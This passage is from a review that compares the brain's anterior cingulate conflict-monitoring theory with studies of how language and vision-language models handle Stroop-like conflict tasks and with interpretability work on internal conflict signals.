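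Other studies of brain damage have had conflicting results. Cipolotti and colleagues cite one in which 15 patients had surgery on the ACC in both hemispheres, and those with larger lesions did worse on the Stroop task. Another study, of 63 patients, also implicated the ACC, but a comparison of 16 patients with ACC damage and 15 without found no significant difference.

Sheth, Mian and colleagues reported in 2012 that the congruency sequence effect disappeared after such surgery, which looked like direct support for the theory. But in a later experiment, people who had no surgery did the same task twice, and the effect disappeared in them too. Schmidt concludes that practice removed it.

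### Is conflict detection a coherent idea?

Cipolotti and colleagues also raise three objections to the theory that, they argue, would apply even if the lesion results had come out differently.

They first deny that complex behaviour requires a separate controller. They point out that large language models can hold long conversations and choose complex responses over simple ones, although nothing in the models' design resembles a controller or a detector that activates it. This shows that engineers do not have to build in a controller, but training could still produce one, and researchers can find out only by looking inside the models.

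The next objection concerns the word "detection". A person can detect a flash of light because the flash could also have gone unnoticed, but neurons are simply connected and do not notice one another. Defenders can accept this and drop the word, since the conflict unit of 2001 multiplies two activations and the model works the same way whether or not this is called detection.

The third and most important objection is that the controller would have to produce the signal that is meant to guide it. Whether two actions conflict depends on the person's goal. For someone trying to type "kilo", typing "kilt" is as much a mistake as typing "kill", even though only "kill" comes from hitting a key next to the O. A useful conflict signal would therefore have to reflect the goal, and keeping track of the goal is the controller's job.

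The 2001 model partly answers this objection, because its loop adjusts control usefully without any information about the goal. But the loop works only because the modeller has already chosen which pathway to strengthen. The objection therefore applies to a monitor that determines what to do, but not to one that only adjusts how strongly to do it.

### Recordings from single neurons

Brain scans measure the combined activity of many neurons, so recording from individual neurons is a more direct way to look for a conflict monitor. In monkeys, such recordings have mostly not found ACC neurons that signal conflict. *Value, search, persistence and model updating in anterior cingulate cortex* (Kolling, Wittmann and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that recorded from a large sample of ACC neurons and found none that coded the difficulty of responding. Instead, each neuron had a preferred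 response and became active whenever there was some evidence for that response.

Such neurons could still produce what looks like a conflict signal in a scanner. In the earlier example of RED in blue ink, the activations of the two response units added up to 1.1 on the hard trial and 0.95 on the easy one. A scanner that registered only the total would show more activity on the hard trial, even though no neuron had measured the conflict. In the 2001 model's terms, the scanner would be detecting the response units, and there might be no conflict unit.

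There are several ways to reconcile the monkey recordings with the human scans. Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023) note in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* that the monkey experiments have mostly used other tasks, such as cancelling an eye movement already being prepared. Monkeys also need extensive training before they show anything like a Stroop effect, whereas people show it immediately. Anatomically, about 70% of people have an extra fold next to the ACC that macaques lack, and recordings in monkeys come mainly from one bank of the groove above the ACC. One group interpreted some monkey neurons as conflict cells, but Fu and colleagues consider this debatable.

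Researchers can record from single neurons in people only when patients already need electrodes in the brain, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures. These recordings have given the theory more support. Sheth and colleagues found neurons in the dorsal ACC whose firing reflected the mental load of the current trial and of recent ones. *Conflict monitoring mechanism at the single-neuron level* (2018) reports neurons in the lower part of the ACC that signalled conflict in an emotional version of the Stroop task, in 12 patients with epilepsy or mood disorders.

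The most detailed evidence comes from Fu, Rutishauser and colleagues in *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex* (2022). They recorded from patients during two tasks that involved three kinds of conflict. Some neurons signalled conflict, some signalled errors, and some signalled how probable conflict was. According to the 2023 review by Fu and colleagues, the activity of these probability neurons changed after each trial in proportion to the conflict the patient had just experienced. Their activity also predicted response times better than conflict on the previous trial did. This is close to the 2001 equation, in which control is a running average of past conflict, and is probably the best evidence that the brain computes something similar.

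The details fit less well. The 2001 model has a single conflict unit that is active both before and after a response. In people, different neurons signal conflict at these two times, and the pattern of activity at one time does not carry over to the other. Brain scans cannot tell the two signals apart, so earlier studies that linked ACC activity to later adjustments may have mixed them up. (In monkeys, neurons that signal conflict after a response are common; it is the earlier signal that is missing.)

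Some neurons also appear to signal errors separately from conflict. Yeung and colleagues explained the error-related negativity (ERN) as a burst of conflict after a mistake, which would make a separate error signal unnecessary. But Fu's doctoral thesis, *Representations of Action Monitoring and Cognitive Control by Single Neurons*, reports that error neurons were distinct from conflict neurons and that their firing varied with the size of the ERN from trial to trial. In the recordings described in MDedge's *Error neuron EEG findings could open future clinical applications*, 99 of 618 neurons in the dorsal ACC fired more after errors, as did 118 of 553 in the pre-supplementary motor area, a neighbouring region that helps prepare movements.

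The error signal also seems to start in the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area. It appears there about 100 milliseconds after the mistake, and in the dorsal ACC about 30 milliseconds later. Fu and colleagues infer that the ACC receives the error signal and uses it to adjust control. The thesis supports the inference that the ACC adjusts control. In the dorsal ACC, but not in the pre-supplementary motor area, the coordination between error neurons and the ERN predicted whether people slowed down after a mistake.

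Researchers also disagree about whether there is one conflict signal or many. The 2022 recordings contained both a component common to different tasks and components specific to each. Badre describes a study that recorded electrical activity inside the brain during three conflict tasks. The researchers could detect conflict from the activity within each task, but the patterns they found in one task did not identify conflict in the others.

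Kolling and colleagues doubt that the human neurons signal conflict. They argue that neurons representing alternative actions would also be more active on incongruent trials, because those trials have more possible responses than congruent ones. This objection applies to the load signals that Sheth and colleagues found, which were the human evidence available in 2016. It applies less strongly to neurons that track the probability of conflict over many trials.

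### Other explanations of the same activity

Clairis and Lopez-Persem (2023), in *Debates on the dorsomedial prefrontal/dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, count more than fifteen mental processes that researchers have linked to this area, including pain, physical effort and the sense of time. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain many of these links at once. According to all of them, the area becomes active when a person needs to change something, so distinguishing each one from conflict monitoring takes a separate experiment.

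The expected value of control theory comes from Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, the last two of whom co-wrote the 2001 paper. It extends conflict monitoring to account for the unpleasantness of concentrating. On this theory, the ACC estimates whether more control would be worth the effort. Suppose that concentrating harder would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 95%, but the effort is as unpleasant as losing half a point. If a correct answer earns 2 points, the expected gain is 0.3 points and the effort is not worthwhile. If it earns 10 points, the expected gain is 1.5 points and the effort is worthwhile. The conflict in the item is the same in both cases, so an experiment could distinguish the two theories by offering different rewards for identical items. The value of control rises with the reward, whereas conflict should stay the same or fall as people concentrate harder.

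In Alexander and Brown's predicted response-outcome model, the ACC predicts the results of possible actions and responds when the actual result is surprising. Incongruent trials would then activate the ACC because they bring unexpected errors or delays. Surprise could also explain the founding experiment by Carter and colleagues, in which incongruent trials produced more ACC activity when they were rare. A better test would use congruent trials in a block where nearly all the others are incongruent. These trials are surprising but contain little conflict, so this model and the conflict-monitoring theory make opposite predictions about them.

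Direct comparisons of the theories have not settled the matter. An imaging study of 23 people favoured the predicted response-outcome model over the expected value of control theory. Supporters of the expected value of control theory replied that the study had misrepresented it. An independent study of 97 people trying to regulate their emotions favoured the expected value of control theory. Clairis and Lopez-Persem found no study that formally compared all the main theories.

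Kolling and colleagues emphasise foraging, in which an animal that finds food must decide whether to eat it or keep looking. They argue that the ACC signals, among other things, how valuable it would be to search elsewhere. In their experiment, people chose between a default option and a search among alternatives, and the value of searching was almost unrelated to the difficulty of the choice. ACC activity followed the value of searching, with only a weak effect of difficulty late in the decision.

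The crucial case is a choice in which searching is obviously better, because its search value is high but it is easy and creates little conflict. Shenhav and others ran experiments with a wider range of values and concluded that difficulty explained the activity. Kolling and colleagues reply that people make very easy choices too quickly for a scanner to detect a value signal. The two sides have published six papers and still disagree.

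A second experiment by the same group is harder to explain by difficulty. People responded to a target that sometimes appeared in an unexpected place. One colour meant future targets would appear nearby, and another meant the unexpected location was a one-off. Both kinds of surprise slowed people down, but the ACC was active only when they had to revise their expectations about future targets.

The simplest rival explanation is that the ACC is active for as long as a person is working on a trial. People take longer on incongruent trials, and a scanner cannot easily distinguish longer activity from stronger activity. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* warns that the standard comparison of incongruent with congruent trials has this flaw. Ruggeri, Meziane and colleagues (2019), in *A fine-grained time course investigation of brain dynamics during conflict monitoring*, used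 scalp recordings, which have much better timing than scanners. During a Stroop task, ACC activity lasted longer on incongruent trials but was not significantly stronger.

Researchers can separate the effects of response time and conflict by comparing congruent and incongruent trials with equal response times, or by using a slow task with no conflict. In one such task, people clicked when an image disappeared, and the area was more active the longer they waited. But time doesn't fully explain the activity, because in a task that rewarded speed, activity was higher on faster trials. Clairis and Lopez-Persem note that supporters of each of the main theories have found effects that remain after controlling for response time. Defenders of conflict monitoring can add that conflict slows responses, so controlling for response time may also remove some of the effect of conflict.

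Several of these theories may be right. The ACC may carry different signals at different moments, or neighbouring parts of it may do different jobs. Researchers have used at least ten names for the area and do not always draw its borders in the same place, so some of those who disagree may be describing different parts of the brain.

### What activity in the ACC can show

Disagreement about what the ACC does matters even to people who only want to use brain scans as evidence. Someone who sees ACC activity during a new task may conclude that the task involves conflict. Inferring a mental process from brain activity in this way is called reverse inference. The founding experiments instead created conflict and then measured activity.

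Bayes' rule shows how much the backward step is worth. If *C* means that conflict occurred and *A* means that the ACC was active, then

*P*(*C*|*A*) = *P*(*A*|*C*)*P*(*C*) / [*P*(*A*|*C*)*P*(*C*) + *P*(*A*|not *C*)*P*(not *C*)].

Suppose that the ACC is active in 80% of tasks with conflict and in 40% of tasks without it, and that before the scan a researcher thinks it equally likely that the new task involves conflict or not. These are invented figures. After seeing ACC activity, the probability of conflict is

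0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67.

So the scan has raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.67. If every task with conflict activated the ACC, the probability would be only 0.71. If instead only 5% of tasks without conflict activated it, the probability would be 0.94. More evidence that conflict activates the ACC therefore adds little. The inference depends on how rarely other things activate the ACC, and it is one of the most commonly active areas in brain imaging.

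### What to look for in a model

Anyone who claims that a language model has a counterpart to the ACC has to choose among these accounts, because each describes a different quantity.

| If the ACC signals | A model's counterpart would be | To separate it from conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A quantity that rises when two responses compete and then strengthens task-relevant processing | (the standard for the others) |
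| The expected value of control | An estimate of what more effort would gain, minus its cost | Change the stakes but keep the item the same |
| Surprising outcomes | Predictions of what will follow each response, and a signal when they are wrong | Make congruent items the rare ones |
| The value of searching elsewhere | An estimate of how good the alternatives to the current approach are | Make switching the obvious choice |
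| Time on task | The amount of processing the model has done so far | Compare items that take equally many steps |

Time on task could apply only to a model that writes out its reasoning, since a single forward pass always has the same length. The other four quantities will often rise together on hard items, so a probe that separates easy Stroop items from hard ones could be detecting any of them.

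If Cipolotti and colleagues are right about the lesion results, people can do the Stroop task without a working ACC, but they do it less well after damage to the left lateral frontal lobe. A researcher who wants to know why a model names the ink color correctly may therefore find a closer comparison in whatever keeps the instruction active in the brain than in a conflict monitor.

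## How models perform when cues conflict

Two studies have given Stroop items to transformers and reached opposite conclusions. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, argue that the architecture lacks the control people use to resolve conflict. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, argue that ordinary training can produce such control without a dedicated component. Both groups accept that nobody designed a controller into these models, but they interpret the scores differently. They also presented the task in quite different ways.

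### Long lists of coloured words

Patel and colleagues (preprint March 2025; PNAS Nexus, June 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models from 2024. They showed each model an image of up to 40 words and asked it either to read the words or to name their colours. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes five kinds of list: colour words in matching ink, colour words in mismatched ink, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X.

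On lists of five colour words printed in mismatched ink, GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57% with 10 words, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words but only 24% with 40. People stay at around 95% even in tests lasting up to an hour.

Mixed lists were harder still. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, the journal's news release, puts accuracy on their mismatched items near zero. (Dolan gives 1% for GPT-4o at both 20 and 40 words and 10% for Claude at 40, without mentioning mixed lists. These are probably the mixed-list results, since the release gives 15% and 24% for 40-word lists in which every word was mismatched.)

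The models could evidently distinguish the colours, because they named the colours of the X strings almost perfectly. They also read words almost perfectly at every length. When they failed to name a word's colour, they gave the word instead.

Patel's explanation is that a transformer has no explicit mechanism for putting a goal in charge. In people, on this account, the goal can suppress a habitual response from the outset. Transformer attention can only give the habit less weight, which Patel calls a soft constraint. The arithmetic of attention shows what "soft" means here. An attention head gives each position a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

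weight of position *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / ∑ⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Softmax attention gives every position some weight, so a soft constraint can weaken as a list gets longer. If the relevant position scores 3 and all the others score 0, the relevant position gets 83% of the weight when there are 5 positions, but only 34% when there are 40.

But training can also make the scores larger. With a score of 6, the relevant position would keep 91% of the weight among 40 positions. The X strings are a bigger problem for this explanation, because naming their colours also requires picking out one item from 40, and the models could do that. On long lists, they lost the ability to report a word's colour instead of its meaning, and it isn't obvious why that should be harder for the thirtieth word than for the third.

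Control is also a soft constraint in the 2001 model by Botvinick and colleagues, because it strengthens the colour pathway without switching off the word pathway. If soft constraints ruled out executive control, they would rule it out in that model too.

According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models also fail "to up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference". The results behind this claim compare lists of different lengths, not successive items, so they don't test conflict adaptation, although the wording suggests they do. When Hu compared successive items, 12 of 13 models did better on an incongruent item if the previous item was also incongruent.

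People show less interference when incongruent items are frequent, as the conflict-monitoring theory predicts. The two models showed a similar pattern, doing less badly when every word was mismatched than when some words matched. A conflict loop could produce this, but a simpler explanation is possible. A language model writes its answers one after another, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next. In a mixed list, the right answer to a matching word is the word itself, so the list of answers may start to look like a transcript of the words, which the model then continues.

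The same process might explain why length matters. If a model mistakenly reads a word even once, that error becomes an example for it to copy. People, by contrast, tend to become more careful for a few trials after an error.

The position of the errors would help decide between these explanations. A score of 15% on a 40-word list is six correct answers. If GPT-4o did as well on the first five words as it did on a five-word list, then four or five of those six came at the start, and it got almost everything after that wrong. That would suggest that it drifted into reading the words. If the errors began with the first word, that would suggest that something about the larger image caused them.

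### Single items and larger models

Luo and colleagues showed vision-language models one item at a time and gave them two answers to choose from. The first version of their paper covered 108 models. A revised version, retitled *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, covers 47 and adds other kinds of conflict, such as a picture of a backpack labelled "umbrella".

The collapse that Patel and colleagues found does not occur on single Stroop items. The revised version reports an average colour-naming accuracy of 96.8% for matching words and 93.1% for mismatched ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The flanker effects were also small, at 1.3 percentage points with letters and 3.5 with digits.

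Misleading text lowered accuracy more when it was written on pictures. Accuracy in naming the object fell from 97.7% to 81.3% when the wrong word was written across it. When the label contradicted a property of the picture, such as "miserable" on an elated person, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 56.2%. This last result may not be a failure of control, because it can be reasonable to give the label some weight. A caption is usually good evidence about a picture, and a person's mood is partly a matter of judgement, whereas the word RED is no evidence about the colour of its ink.

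The paper's overall figures are hard to reconcile with its table. The text gives an average drop from 85.2% to 56.7% across the standard tasks, a larger drop than the table shows for any task except the one with contradictory properties. The two sets of figures may cover different models. The Stroop effect was highly significant in the paper's first version, which included a wider range of models, so its size seems to depend heavily on which models the researchers include.

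Luo and colleagues emphasise model size. "Computation" in their new title means the number of parameters. In the paper's first version, models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters were near perfect on congruent items and below chance on incongruent ones. The largest models, with around 100 billion, were near perfect on both.

They compare this with experiments that control how long people can process an item before responding. People make many errors on incongruent items when they have less than about 400 milliseconds, but most of the congruency effect disappears when they have more time. By this analogy, making a model larger is like giving a person more time to respond.

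The analogy between a larger model and a person with more time is loose, because the larger model is a different system that may have been trained differently. The analogy also leaves out the purpose of a conflict monitor, which would make a system work harder on the items that need it. A model has the same number of parameters for every item. The result shows that larger models resolve conflict better, but it doesn't show whether they detect it.

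The study also used "squared" tasks, in which the possible answers contain conflicts of their own, to make sure that the models were processing the conflict. In the Stroop version, the model has to choose the option whose meaning matches the target's ink. If the target is RED in blue ink, the options might be BLUE in red ink and RED in blue ink, and the first is correct. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models averaged 59.1% when everything was congruent and 36.6% when everything was incongruent.

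A simple shortcut could produce the below-chance score that Luo and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conflict and as evidence against shortcuts. In the example, the wrong option looks exactly like the target. A model that always chose the option most similar to the target would get every item like this wrong and every congruent item right.

### Conflict tasks in text

Written versions of these tasks let researchers test models that cannot process images. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the results with published human data. In their Stroop task, a written colour label replaces the ink, and the model has to give the label and ignore the word. The flanker task uses rows of typed arrows. In the go/no-go task, the model should answer PRESS to one colour and WITHHOLD otherwise.

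| Measure | People | All 54 models | The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: accuracy lost on incongruent trials | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Flanker: accuracy lost on incongruent trials | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.9 points |
| Go/no-go: pressing when the right answer was to withhold | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |

The models' Stroop accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the distracting word on 37.6% of incongruent trials, about five in six of their errors. People did so on 4.2% of incongruent trials, a little over half of their errors.

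Most of the excess interference was in the smaller models. Only three of the nine largest showed more interference than people, and their average excess of 4.3 percentage points was within the margin of error. This fits Luo and colleagues' claim that size helps, though Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and interference across all 54 models.

The average congruency effect for the flanker task is misleading because only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance on congruent rows. A model that always answers LEFT gets half the items right in both conditions and shows no interference, so a small effect is informative only if the model can do the task. Weak models pull the average down. Among the 18 models that beat chance, accuracy fell by about 38 points on incongruent rows.

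On the go/no-go task, the largest models never made a mistake that people made on about a fifth of the trials. This is poor evidence that the models have better self-control. People make the mistake because they have to respond quickly and get used to pressing, but the text version has no time limit and so may not create the same urge to press. Changing a task's format can evidently remove the conflict it is supposed to create, and could also add difficulties unrelated to conflict.

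Hou and colleagues also tested whether psychological categories such as "cognitive control" help to predict how models perform. If models had a general capacity for control, a model's scores on the flanker and go/no-go tasks should help to predict its Stroop score, even after accounting for its general ability. Across all the categories they used, adding scores from other tasks in the same category reduced the prediction error by 3%, which was within the margin of error. About 15% of random groupings of the tasks reduced it at least as much. A model's poor Stroop score is therefore weak evidence of a general lack of control.

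A second study of text tasks comes closer to Patel's conclusion. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models from three families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, compared with about seven for people. But they scored below published human norms on a flanker task, in which, for example, the correct answer is "yes" if the middle letter of a row is C and "no" if it is B.

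The models also did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the rule from being told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. People usually get 70–80% right, and every model scored well below that, even when the prompt spelled out a strategy for responding to feedback. In one respect this task is closer to conflict monitoring than a flanker task is, because success depends on changing one's approach after errors.

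On long Stroop lists, a person who starts reading the words instead of naming their colors may have lost track of the instruction. A model still has the instruction word for word in its input, so when it makes the same error, it is unlikely to have forgotten the instruction in the human sense. The failure is more likely one of control, with the instruction losing its influence on the answer.

Some of the flanker errors may come from miscounting, without any competition between responses. A person can find the middle letter of CCCBCCC by looking at it, but a language model receives the row as tokens, each of which may contain one letter or several, and has to work out which letter is in the middle. This is close to counting, and GPT-4 performed erratically on the letter-counting test that Ku and colleagues describe.

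The experiment by Teker and colleagues showed that the wording of the prompt also matters. De Langis and colleagues used 30 versions of each prompt so that their results would not depend on a single wording.

### Other explanations for the failures

In these results, many models follow the distracting cue more often than people do. Researchers would have to rule out other causes of these errors before inferring that the models lack a control mechanism.

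Image resolution could contribute to the results on long lists. In an image of fixed size, each word in a list of 40 gets an eighth of the space it would get in a list of five. The results with X strings show that the colours remained readable, but they may still have become weaker cues. A model may be able to identify a faint colour when nothing competes with it, but not when a legible word does. Researchers could test this by enlarging the image along with the list, or by making the colours in a short list fainter.

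Another possible cause is that the models lost their place in the list. Suppose a model skips the ninth word of a 40-word list and names every other colour correctly. If the researchers score the answers by position, every answer after the eighth is one place out. With six equally common colours, about five of those answers would still match by chance, so the model would score about 13 out of 40, or 33%, after a single slip. But the models did well on the X strings, where keeping their place should be at least as hard, so this is unlikely to be the main cause.

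People also have an advantage over the models because they can look at one word at a time, which amounts to cutting the image into pieces. The fairest comparison would give a model 40 separate images, one per word. The single-item results from Luo and colleagues suggest that a good model would then do far better, though they did not test the same models on both formats.

Time pressure also complicates the comparison. Most human conflict tasks ask people to respond quickly, and some of their errors come from haste. The models in *CogBattery* had no deadline, and Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions. With written items and unlimited time, people might make almost no errors, which would make the models look worse. But a model that has to answer immediately cannot spend longer on a hard item, so it is unclear whether to compare it with people who are rushed or people who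 have unlimited time.

The models may also recognise the tests. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten mismatched words without instructions. It identified the Stroop test and attempted it, but got three of the ten colours wrong. Training on examples of the test might help more than recognising it, and Hou and colleagues did not check whether their published materials were in the models' training data.

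The tested models are also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been out for about two years when the study appeared in PNAS Nexus. Patel and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up in September 2025 with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and TechRadar reports that they found only "slight" improvements. But those models are now more than a year old. *CogBattery* is more recent but includes no closed models. No published study seems to have repeated the long-list test on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they still fail.

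At least one model in the follow-up, GPT-5, could already do the Stroop task flawlessly in its "Thinking" mode by writing and running a program. Patel objects that this avoids the test. People can cheat too, for example by blurring their vision so that they can't read the words, but that wouldn't count as resolving the conflict. Patel extends the objection to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

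The objection is convincing for code, because a program that measures the colour of the pixels never processes the word and so has no conflict to resolve. It is less convincing for written reasoning. A model that writes "name the ink, ignore the word" before each answer still has the word in its input, so it is exercising control when it favours the ink. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, models that wrote out their reasoning did better on the flanker task but not on card sorting.

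Patel also accepts that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, but regards this as task-specific control, unlike the general control that people have. If neither practice nor reasoning counts, it is hard to see how a model could pass. A better test of general control would be a conflict task that the model has not practised, with no tools allowed.

Patel told Dolan that a few of the models were inconsistent about whether they used code. If a model used code more often for mismatched words than for X strings in lists of the same length, something in the model would be responding to the conflict and changing its strategy. That would be better evidence of a conflict monitor than a high score.

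## Signals of conflict and error inside language models

More direct evidence has to come from inside the models, and several groups have looked for signals of conflict or error by reading and changing models' activations. The four parts of a conflict monitor (competing responses, a measurement of the competition, a route to control and a resulting adjustment) give a standard for judging their results. Competing responses are easy to find, but a route to control is much harder to find, partly because the transformer's design limits where it could be.

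### Where a feedback loop can run

During one forward pass, information moves through the layers in one direction. Suppose that layer 20 of a 40-layer model detects that "red" and "blue" are both active. Layers 21 to 40 can use this to resolve the conflict, for instance by adding a vector to the residual stream that cancels "red". But layer 8, which may have identified the ink colour, won't run again for this token, so it can't process the ink more thoroughly.

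This doesn't rule out a conflict monitor. In the 2001 model by Botvinick and colleagues, conflict on one trial changes control on the next, so the loop runs between trials. A language model would need a similar way for conflict at one token to affect control at a later one, and language models have two paths that could do this.

Attention is one way a conflict signal can affect the processing of later tokens. While processing a new token, each layer can use what the layer below it produced for earlier tokens, so layer 21 can use a conflict signal that layer 20 computed several tokens ago. Because attention gives a layer no access to the output of layers above it, a signal that first appears in layer 20 can affect only higher layers through attention alone, however many tokens follow.

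The other path is the text. The model chooses a token after the last layer, and that token enters the first layer on the next pass, where it can influence all the computation that follows. This path carries little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, holds 5,376 numbers for each token. A model uses this path once for each token of reasoning it writes before answering, so a model that answers immediately in one word has not used it by the time it answers.

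### Adaptation across two coloured words

Hu's experiment tests whether a mismatch between word and ink affects how a model handles the next word. The model sees two coloured words in a single image and names both inks in order, so it has already written its first answer when it gives the second. Of the 13 models, 12 did better on a mismatched second word when the first was also mismatched. Hu used six colours, and the two words in an image never shared one, either as ink or as word, so simple repetition can't explain this result. The learning that Schmidt suspected in people can't explain it either, because the model's weights stay fixed and nothing carries over from one image to the next. The remaining model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, named every colour correctly, which left it little room to improve.

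Hu also raises the problem that conflict may help a model identify the task. Suppose the first word is RED in red ink and the model writes "red". That answer is correct whether the task is to name the ink or to read the word. If the word is RED in blue ink and the model writes "blue", the answer is correct only if the task is to name the ink. The model's input then contains a worked example of the right rule when it reaches the second word, so its second answer could improve even if the model does not measure conflict.

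Putting an unambiguous example in the instructions before every image could separate the explanations. If the sequence effect then disappeared, the first answer had probably been serving as the example. If the effect remained, a conflict signal would be more plausible.

Hu also searched one model, InternVL 3.5 4B, for groups of sparse features that tend to be active together. Hu found one set of groups for red ink and another, partly overlapping set for the word RED. To find features related to conflict, Hu compared images in which both words were mismatched with images in which only the second was. A group in layers 24 and 25 was more active when both were mismatched.

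Setting this group to zero raised errors on a mismatched second word from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word matched its ink, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when the first word was also mismatched. Performance on matching second words barely changed.

The 2001 network suggests that this result could reflect damage to a unit that applies control rather than to a conflict monitor. Switching off the network's colour-naming unit, which applies control but does not measure conflict, would also ruin performance on incongruent items and spare congruent ones, because the word pathway gives the right answer when word and ink agree. If the conflict unit were switched off instead, control would no longer depend on the previous trial, so the benefit of a preceding incongruent item would disappear.

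In Hu's experiment, the benefit remained after the ablation. Errors had been seven times as common after a matching word as after a mismatched one, and they were still nearly three times as common afterwards. The group may contribute to the sequence effect, but the effect occurs without it, so the ablation seems more likely to have impaired control than monitoring.

The group's activity doesn't settle the question either. The group was more active when both words were mismatched, which fits control better than monitoring. A monitor should be less active on an incongruent item that follows another incongruent one, as in the 1999 flanker scans, because control is already stronger. But an image with two mismatched words also contains two conflicts, and a monitor that added them up would be more active too.

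The features' general role is also unclear. Unlike the colour features, they are active in many unrelated contexts and have no obvious meaning, so Hu suggests that they serve general functions. After the ablation, the model sometimes wrote "ink" repeatedly in place of the second colour, which it had never done before. Hu doesn't report the effect of removing an equally active group of unrelated features, so some of the damage may come from disrupting the model in general. The dictionary of features was also made for the language model on which InternVL is built, before its developers added vision.

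### Competition between two answers

Information about conflict is easy to find in a model. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) compares activations for conflicting passages and for consistent versions of them. For most kinds of conflict, the middle and late layers separated the two with an AUC above 0.85. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen conflicting passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so 0.5 is chance.) This doesn't show that a model monitors conflict, which would require measuring competition between its own possible responses. A contradiction is a property of the text, and any model that represents the text well should represent it.

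Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring such competition. They tested for one of several proposed indicators of consciousness, though they stress that meeting it would not prove that a model is conscious. They gave models a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", along with a false claim that the answer is New York. The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

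To see how active each answer was during the reasoning, the researchers took the model's internal state at one token and one layer and inserted it into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in that state. They repeated this across many tokens and layers and defined the "belief dominance" of an answer *b* during a piece of reasoning *g* as

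BD(*g*, *b*) = (1 / (|*g*| × *L*)) ∑ᵢ∑ₗ ψ(*h*ᵢₗ, *b*)

Here |*g*| is the number of tokens, *L* is the number of layers, and *h*ᵢₗ is the state at token *i* and layer *l*. The function ψ is 1 if the answer appears in any of the texts that the state produces, and 0 otherwise. Belief dominance is therefore the share of internal states that produce the answer. If 900 of 2,000 states produce "Paris" and 400 produce "New York", the scores are 0.45 and 0.20.

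The false claim reduced the true answer's typical lead in these scores from 0.61 to 0.21 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In Gemma 3 27B, it turned a lead of 0.45 into a deficit of 0.35. The researchers then strengthened whichever answer the model had not chosen by adding a state that contained it to the model's activations. Across models and tasks, this moved the final scores in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases. In one comparison, random noise did so in 53% of cases, which is close to chance. So the two answers compete, and their strength affects the outcome.

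For the amount of conflict at each token, the paper uses

*c* = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the shares of layers in which each answer is present at that token. The first part is the product of two activations, as in the 2001 model. The last part lowers the score when the answers are unequally strong. Activations of 0.3 and 0.3 still score 0.09, but activations of 0.1 and 0.9, which have the same product, now score only 0.018.

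Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether conflict makes a model more responsive to instructions about how to resolve it. They gave Llama 300 questions under two instructions, one to trust the user and one to trust its own knowledge, and compared the highest-conflict third of cases with the lowest-conflict third. Llama's answers were more in line with both instructions when conflict was high. When told to trust the user, it adopted the false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it did so in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones.

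The larger change can be explained without a conflict signal. Conflict is high only if both answers are strongly active, and "Paris" usually is, so a high score tends to pick out cases in which "New York" is unusually active. These cases should end in "New York" more often under both instructions. Under the other instruction, however, the rate fell from 11% to 7%, and the case for a conflict signal depends on this fall of four percentage points. The difference between the two instructions was statistically significant, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern (a rise from 28% to 41% under one instruction and a fall from 35% to 30% under the other).

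In another experiment, the researchers increased the conflict directly. They took cases in which Llama had answered "Paris", kept its written reasoning the same, and added a small amount of both answers to its activations. The final answer flipped 10.3% of the time when the instruction was to trust the user, but only 1.4% when it was to trust the model. They conclude that the model tracks conflict and uses it to adjust how closely it follows the instruction.

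But the two groups may not have started equally close to flipping. For example, "Paris" might lead "New York" by 1 point when the instruction favours the user and by 4 points when it favours the model. A 2-point disturbance would then sometimes flip the first answer but never the second, even without a conflict signal. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare cases in which the leading answer started with the same lead.

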